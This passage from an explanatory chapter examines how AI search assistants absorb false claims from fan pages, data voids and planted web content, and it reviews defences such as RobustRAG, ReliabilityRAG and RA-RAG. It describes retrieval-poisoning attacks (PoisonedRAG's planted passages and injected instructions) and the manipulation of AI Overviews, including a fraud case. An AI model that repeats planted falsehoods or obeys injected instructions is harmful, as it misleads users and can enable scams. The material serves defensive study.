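The answers changed after Germain published his story. When Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the overview replied that none were known for it. ChatGPT first made up a list of four other journalists, then, when pressed for real information, called Germain's title fake and linked to his page. In May, Google updated its spam policies to mention attempts to manipulate AI answers, though eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced.

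Correcting one answer doesn't prevent errors on other obscure questions. Germain had also published a page about traffic police who hula-hoop on duty, which included officers he had made up. When the host of the Scientific American podcast searched for the topic during their interview, Google's overview presented two of the invented officers as real.

The same weakness can make a false company look genuine. ProPublica's *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes how reporters investigating a Texas businessman found the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a firm he had registered. According to the site, the firm had more than 850 employees and oil storage on several continents. Google's overview repeated this and named the firm as a notable recipient of an industry award that the site claimed it had won. The reporters found that the phone numbers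 were dead, the executives had left no trace online, and the site's code still contained a placeholder from an AI website builder.

Google told ProPublica that for uncommon search terms like these, there may be no high-quality information to find. Researchers call such gaps data voids, and Google used to show a warning banner above its ordinary search results for some of them. Platformer's *Google gives up on data voids* reports that the banners appeared on about 1.5% of the queries in a March 2024 sample, the last sample before Google stopped showing them.

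Fan topics are full of data voids. Studios don't publish pages for sequels they aren't making, so a fan's page about an imagined sequel may be the only one with that title. The *Salt Lantern* assistant has an advantage because its results include the studio's page.

In a data void, the assistant should say that it found only one unreliable page, or that it found nothing. But in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reports that the chatbots it tested on false claims in the news declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and 0% a year later, after they had adopted web search. NewsGuard attributes part of the rise in errors over the same period to chatbots declining less often.

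When Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" to the possible answers about their conflicting tables, most models were similarly unlikely to choose it. Nine of the 13 gave it an average probability of 20% or less, and some gave it less than 1%. Naming each table's source made little difference for most models.

### Copies that look like agreement

Even a report that a claim is false can help spread it. In 2024, an AI Overview recommended adding glue to pizza to keep the cheese on. When The Verge later asked Google how much glue to use, Google gave the same bad advice, but now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake (Fortune, 2024). The system had found a reputable page with the right words on it but did not account for the article presenting the advice as a mistake.

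Something similar may have protected Germain's title. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published her own page declaring herself the champion, but the chatbot she tried to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article called it false. His explanation is only a plausible guess, because he had also published his claim first.

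Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a table from social media was enough to overturn the models' preference for a government source. Most models even preferred a table with no source that appeared twice over one with a named source that appeared once.

More coverage can also correct an answer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing its fact-checks and again afterwards. Several models initially accepted a fake photograph of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane, but all of them corrected their answers once the fact-check was online. For a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers, while two other Gemini models still called the image real. A page that debunks a claim therefore helps only if the system retrieves it and the model interprets it as a denial.

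### What persuades a model

Wan and colleagues tested which kinds of web page most influence a model's answer when pages disagree. They collected pages that gave opposite answers to disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for each side and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model's answer matched the passage's, counting both orders of presentation. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat. The final set for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

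Every model except GPT-4 sided most often with the passages whose vectors were closest to the question's. How easy a passage was to read made no difference. The researchers then edited passages and compared the effect with that of a control edit, which only thanked the reader at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made the passage less convincing. Adding an opening sentence to say that the text was about the question made the passage considerably more convincing, although the sentence contained no evidence.

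The fan page about *The Salt Lantern* would do well in such a test. A news report that mentions the date in its sixth paragraph, after the studio's reasons for the delay, might do worse.

These results also complicate the obvious explanation for the SCP answers, that the model repeated the stories as fact because of their official style. If a neutral tone doesn't make a passage more convincing, the style may matter mainly because it removes the usual signs of a story, such as dialogue and a narrator. However, Wan and colleagues tested questions with evidence on both sides, while an SCP search returns almost no opposing evidence.

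The models in that experiment are now very old, and they had little chance to judge credibility because the researchers left out the sites' addresses and told the models to use only the text provided. Later studies that named the sources, including the one by Schuster and colleagues, found that models do take the source into account. *Media Source Matters More than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that political bias strongly affects which news articles models cite.

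The studies suggest that models rely heavily on relevance when they have no other cues. Information about the source can change their answers, but they seem to use it imperfectly. All 13 models tested by Schuster and colleagues tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Popularity is a poor guide to accuracy on fan topics, where a parody account can have far more followers than the person who has catalogued every episode.

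Asking a model which sources it trusts doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. Wan and colleagues had models rate how convincing each passage was and found that the ratings had little relation to how often the models' answers agreed with that passage over a conflicting one. Schuster and colleagues compared 13 models on 15 pairs of source types, for 195 cases in total. In 139 cases, the model stated the same preference that its behaviour showed, but more strongly. In 38, it stated a clear preference but its behaviour clearly showed the opposite one. A developer who wants to know how an assistant treats fan wikis should therefore give it conflicting pages and check its answers.

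### Fan accounts on social media

Many invented stories about famous people circulate on social media. In *Proliferation of AI tools drives wave of British royal deepfakes*, Elmas describes a Facebook page, Royal Daily, that posted a fake video of King Charles being arrested. Experts told the Australian news agency AAP that the people behind such posts are probably seeking advertising revenue. But these posts don't show that AI answers repeat the stories.

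The evidence that AI answers repeat fiction and errors from fan pages is thin. The closest case comes from Full Fact, which asked chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Those articles were on websites, though, not posted by a fan account.

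Some AI search tools use posts by ordinary users as sources. Search Engine Journal describes an experiment in which researchers planted such posts in a test system and tried three defences. None stopped the attack without making the results worse. Because poisoning commercial tools would have been unethical, the researchers only measured what those tools cited. Google's Gemini Deep Research relied on user-generated content 12.1% of the time, and OpenAI's equivalent far less. False posts could therefore reach these tools, but the researchers did not measure how often they would affect the answers.

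### Single cases and measured rates

The 20 SCP answers show that the mistake happened repeatedly, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody has reported how many searches it took to find them. Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, mostly about images and videos, but it also didn't publish how many answers it checked. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said that its own website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI raised a similar objection about ChatGPT.

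Two other studies do measure how often AI answers are wrong. In April 2026, The New York Times reported on an analysis that found about nine in ten AI Overviews accurate. ProPublica quotes the newspaper's estimate that this still means tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, and Google's reply that the study has "serious holes". NewsGuard found in August 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, almost double the rate of a year earlier. The figures differ partly because NewsGuard asks about claims it already knows to be false, which is much harder than answering a broad mix of questions. Its figure is also more than a year old, and the models have improved since.

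Neither rate applies directly to fan pages. An assistant may be very reliable on the plot of a famous film, which thousands of pages describe, and unreliable on the release date of a sequel that only one fan has written about. To measure this, researchers would need a sample of the questions people ask about films, games and celebrities, including questions about things that don't exist. They would also have to record which pages the system retrieved for each answer, to distinguish a fan's mistakes from the model's.

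People can do serious harm by planting false answers on obscure topics. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pose as a professional American football player. He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

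## How much should a statement on a fan page count?

The weight given to a statement on a fan page has to depend on the claim as well as the site. The fan wiki that lists a false release date for the *Salt Lantern* sequel may also have the best account of the first film's plot. A single score for the site, such as the 0.40 that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave all user-generated content, will be too high for the date or too low for the plot.

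A statement deserves more weight if its author could check it, if other visitors would notice a mistake, and if nobody gains from a false version. For example, fans can check a claim about the first film, but not one about the studio's plans. An assistant should also be surer of a statement before repeating it if a mistake would do more harm, although the potential harm doesn't change how likely the statement is to be true.

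### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | What a fan page can support alone | What needs an official or independent source | When to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon | Plots, names and episode order in works that are already out | Disputed details, and anything about an unreleased work | The only page mixes canon with invention |
| What fans believe or invent | That a theory or story exists, and what is in it | How many fans share the belief | The user asks whether a theory is true and no official work settles it |
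| Release dates | That fans expect or imagine a date | The date itself | No studio, distributor or news report gives one |
| Living people | Roles, credits and other public work | Health, relationships, religion, crimes and deaths | Only fans or anonymous accounts make the claim |
| Health or money | What fans say they did or bought | Safety, doses, prices, and whether a seller is genuine | No qualified or official source supports the claim |

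Fan pages are most reliable on canon because the evidence is in the work itself, and anyone can check a claim that cites a scene. A page of fan theories is also first-hand evidence of what its author thinks, and no official source could be better evidence of that. But one page shows only that one fan holds the theory, so an assistant needs more evidence before it writes "most fans believe".

A fan who posts a release date is either repeating someone else or guessing. If the post links to the studio's announcement, the assistant should open the link and rely on the announcement. If there is no link, the assistant can still use the post as a lead and search for the date.

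Fans rarely have access to the private lives of the people they admire, and a false statement can hurt someone who isn't part of the conversation. A site's popularity doesn't make it a better source on those people. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues estimated the accuracy of millions of websites and compared it with PageRank, which measures how prominently other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the less accurate half.

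Questions about fan topics sometimes involve health or money. A fan page can be evidence that an actor described a diet in an interview, especially if it links to the interview, but not that the diet is safe. A fan may sincerely recommend a fraudulent ticket shop, and the shop's owner has a reason to pose as a fan, so the assistant should verify the seller with the venue or promoter.

### Bayes' rule and the release date

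Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make to a probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the sequel is already out, and let *E* be the evidence that a fan page lists a release in November 2026. In odds form, the rule is

P(*H*|*E*) / P(¬*H*|*E*) = [P(*H*) / P(¬*H*)] × [P(*E*|*H*) / P(*E*|¬*H*)],

where ¬*H* means that the sequel is not out. The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It is the number of times likelier the page is to list the release if the film is out than if it isn't, and it expresses the page's evidential weight as a number.

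To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before reading the page, the assistant gives the film a 5% chance of being out, perhaps because sequels usually take years and it has found no reviews. Those are odds of 1 to 19. If the page is three times as likely to list a film as released when it is out as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 19. The probability is then 3/22, or about 13.6%, so the film is still probably not out.

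A ratio of three is probably too high for a wiki of invented sequels. Its writers make up release dates whether or not a real film exists, so the ratio may be close to one, which would leave the probability at about 5%. Details count as evidence only if they are harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one, and an invented entry would also include a cast list and plot.

### Three pages with one origin

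Now suppose that two more fan pages give the same date. If the assistant treats all three as independent, it multiplies the odds by three each time:

(1/19) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/19.

The probability rises to 27/46, or 58.7%, and the assistant tells the user that the film is out.

The multiplication is valid only if each author found out separately. For a second page, the correct ratio is

P(*E₂*|*H*, *E₁*) / P(*E₂*|¬*H*, *E₁*),

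which compares how likely the second page is to give the date when the first page already does. A site that automatically copies the wiki will have the date whether or not it is true. Its ratio is one, and the probability stays at 13.6% however many such copies there are. If the editors of the other two sites do a little checking before they copy, each page might have a ratio of 1.2. The probability would then be 18.5%, still a long way from 58.7%.

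An assistant can look for signs of copying. Two pages that misspell a director's name in the same way probably share a source, while agreement on the correct name is weaker evidence of copying. Publication dates, credit lines and links also help. If the assistant can't tell whether matching fan pages copied a release date, it is safer to treat them as one source, since the studio or a news outlet will normally have the date as well.

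The studio's page and the October news report aren't independent either, because the reporter presumably got the date from the studio. That matters little here, because the studio's page is enough to establish the date.

### What the studio's silence adds

Missing evidence can also change the odds. Suppose the studio's page had no release date. If the film had come out in November, there would be perhaps a 5% chance that the page didn't mention it. If the film were not out, the page would certainly not list a past release. The likelihood ratio for a November release is therefore 0.05/1, or 1/20.

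After one fan page and the studio's silence, the odds that the film is already in cinemas are 3/19 × 1/20 = 3/380, a probability of about 0.8%. Wrongly counting the three copies as independent raises the probability to only 6.6%. In the actual search results, the studio's page lists 18 June 2027, which is stronger evidence than silence because a studio is unlikely to advertise a future date for a film already in cinemas.

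A missing statement is informative only when the source would normally have included it and the assistant would have received it. If there is a 10% chance that the fetch tool misses a date because JavaScript adds it to the page, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.145, which makes the missing date weaker evidence, and the probability after one fan page is 2.2% instead of 0.8%. An official site might never have mentioned a minor character's name or a cancelled 1987 tour, so the absence of either means very little.

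### A question the same wiki answers well

Suppose the user asks for the lighthouse keeper's name in the first film. The wiki of invented sequels has a background page about that film, because its writers want their stories to be consistent with it. The page gives the name Maren and the scene where another character uses it.

The assistant has a vague idea from its training that the name might be Maren, with a probability of, say, 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Other fans will soon point out a wrong name, and a mistaken writer could have picked any of several names, so "Maren" might be 40 times more likely to appear on the page if it is the right name than if it isn't. The odds become 40 to 4, a probability of about 91%, which is high enough for the assistant to give the name and mention the source.

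The name and the release date come from the same site, with the same editors and software. The ratio is 40 for the name and at most three for the release date because the writers can check the first film but not the studio's calendar. A system that consulted this wiki only for questions about fan works would miss the name, although a wiki that documents canon would probably have it too.

### How planted pages defeat a count

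Many systems give the model several passages and rely on the true answer to outnumber the false one, without estimating any likelihood ratios. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when somebody plants passages. For each of 100 questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, they added five texts supporting a false answer to a collection of about 2.7 million. The attack needed no access to the retriever or the generator. Google's PaLM 2, which read the five best matches, gave the false answer 97% of the time.

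On average, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. The researchers also varied how many of the five texts were planted, using questions from three benchmarks. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
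| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

If all the other texts had supported the true answer, a majority vote would have been correct with one or two planted texts and failed with three. The model often failed with just one, so it was not simply taking a majority vote. Some of the genuine texts probably didn't contain the answer, in which case few texts would have contradicted even a single planted one.

Removing exact duplicates made no difference, because each planted text had different wording. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five helped, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA, even though only about a tenth of the retrieved texts were planted. Injected instructions worked less well than false statements, succeeding 62% of the time on Natural Questions, partly because the retriever selected fewer of them. The models tested are now old, but a newer model with no other information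 about an obscure subject faces the same problem if every passage it receives is false.

### Estimating a source's accuracy

Weighting sources requires some idea of how accurate each one is. Dong and colleagues at Google estimated the accuracy of web sources using 2.8 billion facts that programs had extracted from web pages. Each fact had a subject, a property and a value, such as a film, its release date and a particular day. The researchers defined a source's accuracy, *A*, as the probability that a value it gives is correct, so a small site isn't penalised for having few facts.

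If a property has one true value and *n* possible false ones, the model assumes that a source gives the true value with probability *A* and each false value with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. The likelihood ratio for a statement from that source is then

*nA* / (1 − *A*).

With an accuracy of 0.8 and ten false values, the ratio is 40, as in the lighthouse example.

The method estimates which facts are true and how accurate each source is together, because each estimate depends on the other. It starts by assuming that every source is equally accurate, works out the most probable value of each fact, updates each source's accuracy to match, and repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize. The results are better when it starts from known facts, where a database has them.

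Extraction programs make far more mistakes than the pages do, so Dong and colleagues modelled the two kinds of error separately. In their example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan, but some of the five extraction programs are unreliable, so together they produce 12 readings of each nationality. Counting the readings gives a tie, but the model can identify the unreliable programs and give their readings less weight. The same distinction would avoid blaming a wiki of invented sequels for an extraction error, such as when a program drops the notice that everything there is fiction and records a date as a fact about a real film.

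The method can also estimate accuracy separately for each kind of fact on a site, so a fan wiki could have one score for characters and another for release dates. That kind of weighting would suit this chapter's examples, but there is often too little data for it. About three-quarters of the web addresses yielded fewer than five facts. When a source has too few facts, the system merges it with others from the same site.

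Dong and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen sites with estimated accuracies above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Another 12 had too many trivial facts. One Hindi film site, for example, listed the language of each film as Hindi. A fan wiki could also earn a high score from trivial facts, even if its rumours were unreliable. The calculation doesn't account for copying either, because it treats sources as independent. The researchers left the detection of copied sites across the whole web as an open problem.

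Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply a similar idea to RAG. Their system, RA-RAG, asks the same set of questions of each source separately, using only that source's documents. It groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a vote, at first with equal weights. Each source's estimated accuracy, *wᵢ*, is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer. With *N* sources, its weight in the next round is

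*vᵢ* = *N wᵢ* − 1.

One of the paper's examples is the return date of the eighth season of the TV series *Shameless*. Of six sources, three gave no date, two gave November 2018, and one gave November 2017, which was correct. A simple majority vote would have chosen the wrong date. The estimated accuracies were 0.26 and 0.32 for the two wrong sources and 0.89 for the right one. Under the formula, the wrong date scores 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and the right date scores 4.34.

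Most tests used artificial sources that mixed true and false documents in known proportions. RA-RAG performed well even when more than four of nine sources were mostly false, while equal voting did much worse. But RA-RAG weights all sources equally in its first round, so if most of them repeated the same false answers, it would mark the accurate sources as unreliable, and later rounds would reinforce the mistake.

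Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real people, including the owner of an X account that shares breaking news, using 244 posts from January 2025. The researchers' own checks found 74% of the posts true, and the system estimated 66%. It judged individual posts correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for claims by two politicians. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy to a shortage of other sources on very recent news. The same shortage would affect a fan account that posts about a film before anyone else does.

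Estimates of a source's reliability need regular updates. A fan account can post accurately for years and then be hacked, and it will keep its high weight until the next update.

### Giving the model credibility scores

A system can tell the generator how credible each document is and let it write the answer, instead of holding a vote. Hwang and colleagues describe two such methods from 2024. In credibility-aware generation, by Pan and colleagues, the application labels each document's credibility as high or low, based on its source's reputation, and includes the label in the prompt. CrAM, by Deng and colleagues, instead changes the model's attention so that it draws less on documents with low credibility scores.

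Hwang and colleagues object that reputation doesn't help with obscure sources and may not match accuracy. They also criticise CrAM for basing its scores on information already in the language model, since retrieval is meant to supply information the model lacks. A model with no information about the *Salt Lantern* sequel has no good basis for scoring a page about it.

A developer could keep either mechanism but have the application score each page for the particular question, so that the wiki could get "high" for a question about the lighthouse keeper and "low" for one about the release date. If the model pays less attention to a whole fan page, though, it also draws less on the notice that the page is fiction. The application should put that notice in its own label, outside the text it is suppressing.

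### Answering from each page alone

When a model reads all the passages together, one of them can affect how it reads the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. If the model has no tools while it answers from each passage, an injected instruction or a false date can affect only the answer from its own passage.

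In one version, a program collects the keywords from each answer and counts each word once per answer. It keeps the words with a count of at least

min(0.2*n*, 3),

where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords, without seeing the passages again. With ten answers, a word must appear in two of them, so one bad passage can't introduce a word by itself. With three answers, as in the film search, the threshold is 0.6 and every word gets through, including the false date. The settings would have to change for such a small set.

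Given ten passages, the Mistral 7B model answered 71% of a set of news questions correctly with RobustRAG and 69% without it. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one added passage. This guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which ordinary tests can't. But when the model wrote longer answers, in this case short biographies, RobustRAG lowered its quality score from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, probably because a list of keywords loses much of what the passages contained.

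The newer *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page alone. A second model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The program finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and uses only those pages to generate the final answer. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages.

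In the film search, the studio's page and the news report agree with each other and contradict the fan wiki, so they form the largest consistent set and the wiki's false date is dropped. If one more site copies the wiki, each date has two sources, and the ranking breaks the tie. The true date is chosen if sources are ranked by reliability, but the false one is chosen if they are ranked by similarity to the question, because the wiki fits it best. If two sites copy the wiki, the false date has three sources against two and is chosen whatever the ranking.

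Shen and colleagues compared the methods on 100 news questions with GPT-4o mini, using ten passages and planting one false passage. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

| Method | No false passage | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG also scored nearly as well as ordinary RAG on biographies, at 80.1 compared with 81.0, while RobustRAG scored 61.2. Its lead over RobustRAG was less consistent in answering questions. On a set of trivia questions, both methods scored 60.4% when the false passage ranked first. ReliabilityRAG adds a modest amount of computation, which raised the typical time per question with Mistral 7B from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

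Checking all possible sets becomes slow with many pages, so for 50 pages the program draws 20 random samples of two pages each, choosing higher-ranked pages more often. It answers from each sample and looks for the largest set of samples whose answers don't contradict each other. In a test with injected instructions, the malicious page was in the final set for 0.8% of questions when it ranked last, 12.3% when it ranked 25th, and 61.4% when it ranked first. An attack designed to evade the contradiction check raised the figure for the first-ranked page to 72.4%, but the final answers were no less accurate.

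Xiang and colleagues instead ignore rank because an attacker may be able to manipulate it. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent two decades making the top places hard to capture. Each approach is reasonable for some questions. Reaching first place for "best-selling car" takes a great deal of work. But a page about an imagined sequel can rank first because no other page has that title, as in Google's *Encanto* answer, and its rank is then no evidence that it is accurate.

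Both methods also need more useful pages than malicious ones, which Xiang and colleagues point out is true of any method that works from the passages alone. In the news questions that Shen and colleagues used, only 26% of the retrieved passages, on average, contained the right answer word for word. Ten search results may therefore include only two or three that support the right answer, and an attacker may need to plant only three or four to outnumber them. An obscure fan topic may have no useful page besides the fan page itself.

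### When the fan page is the best source

The main objection to giving fan pages low weight is that the person who knows most about a niche subject is often a fan. A system that gives these pages little weight will discard the best evidence or rank a careless newspaper paragraph above it. A fan who has spent 20 years collecting tickets and set lists from a band's 1987 tour is a better source on a cancelled date than a reporter who mentions the tour in passing.

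Making the weight depend on the claim resolves part of this objection, because the fan's site can have a high weight for tour dates and a low one for the singer's health. Measuring accuracy instead of popularity also helps. Of the 85 sites that Dong and colleagues judged trustworthy, only 20 had a PageRank score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking by links would have placed the other 65 low.

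A system that uses a limited number of sources should also skip those that don't address the question, even if they are respected. Hwang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 sources. When RA-RAG used the four most accurate sources regardless of topic, it answered 68.9% of questions correctly. When it went down the list until it had four relevant sources, accuracy rose to 76.8%. Using all 1,000 gave 78.0% but required over 100 times as much text. For the 1987 tour, a system following this rule would skip the newspapers that don't mention the cancelled date and reach the fan's site.

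The objection still partly holds, because cross-checking works only where sources overlap, and the most valuable fan site is the one with facts nobody else has. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well on specialised topics for this reason. A developer can check the site's tour dates against other sources where they overlap, and reasonably assume that the rest are about as accurate. But accurate tour dates are not a good reason to trust a sudden claim that the band is about to reunite.

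Evidence on the page can also make up for the lack of other sources. If the fan has posted a scan of a refund notice from the venue, the reader can judge the notice itself as well as the fan's reliability. Someone could forge it, but few people would take the trouble over a concert from 1987. Forgery is more likely when a claim could move money or damage a reputation, so a scan deserves less weight in those cases.

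### What the answer should include

The assistant's answer has to let the user judge the claim. It should at least name the source, and it should also say what kind of source it is, since "according to a fan wiki" is more helpful than the name of a site the user has never seen. For the lighthouse keeper, the assistant could say that her name is Maren, according to a fan wiki that cites the scene.

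Attributing a claim to its source doesn't always make it acceptable to repeat. "A fan account says the actor is seriously ill" may accurately describe the post, but it still spreads the rumour. For claims like this about living people, the assistant should say that it found no reliable report and leave out the details.

A claim labelled as fiction must keep that label when an AI system retrieves and repeats it. Models can do this if they receive the label with the claim. In one of the tests by Zou and colleagues, a planted text described an alternate universe in which John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera*. GPT-4 answered that Williams was the composer in an alternate universe, then added that the real composer was Andrew Lloyd Webber. It could add the correction because its training data included the real composer, which would not be the case for a new film. The automatic scoring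 counted this answer as a successful attack because it contained Williams's name. Developers who test how an assistant handles fan fiction should therefore read the answers, not just search them for the invented date.

An assistant should report a disagreement when each side has some standing. A character may have red hair in a novel and black hair in the film adaptation, and both are canon. A method that keeps only the largest consistent set of pages would drop one of them. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future system could detect several well-supported sets and either present each view or ask the user which one they mean. The date on the wiki of invented sequels doesn't conflict with the studio's information in this sense because it is part of a story, so telling the user that "sources differ" on whether the film is out would be misleading. If the user mentions the November date, the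 assistant can explain where it came from.

Sometimes the right answer is that the assistant doesn't know. Suppose a correct answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one costs *c*, and declining is worth nothing either way. Answering is worthwhile when the probability *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If giving the wrong name for a lighthouse keeper does as much harm as giving the right one does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. It should be more than 99% sure of a statement about a drug if a wrong statement does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. These harms and benefits are judgements that nobody can measure precisely, but the formula shows why 91% confidence is enough for the first question and far too little for the second.

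The application has to enforce this threshold, because a weighted vote picks the answer with the most weight even if that answer came from one poor source and no other source gave one. RA-RAG uses a separate model to check whether each source's documents support the answer drawn from them, and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if they don't. A developer could add a similar check on the total weight behind the winning answer.

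An assistant that refuses by saying "There is no sequel" is making a factual claim, which needs its own evidence, such as a statement from the studio. If the assistant has found only the fan wiki, it should tell the user that it found no announcement of a sequel, only a page on a site for invented films, and leave the calendar unchanged.
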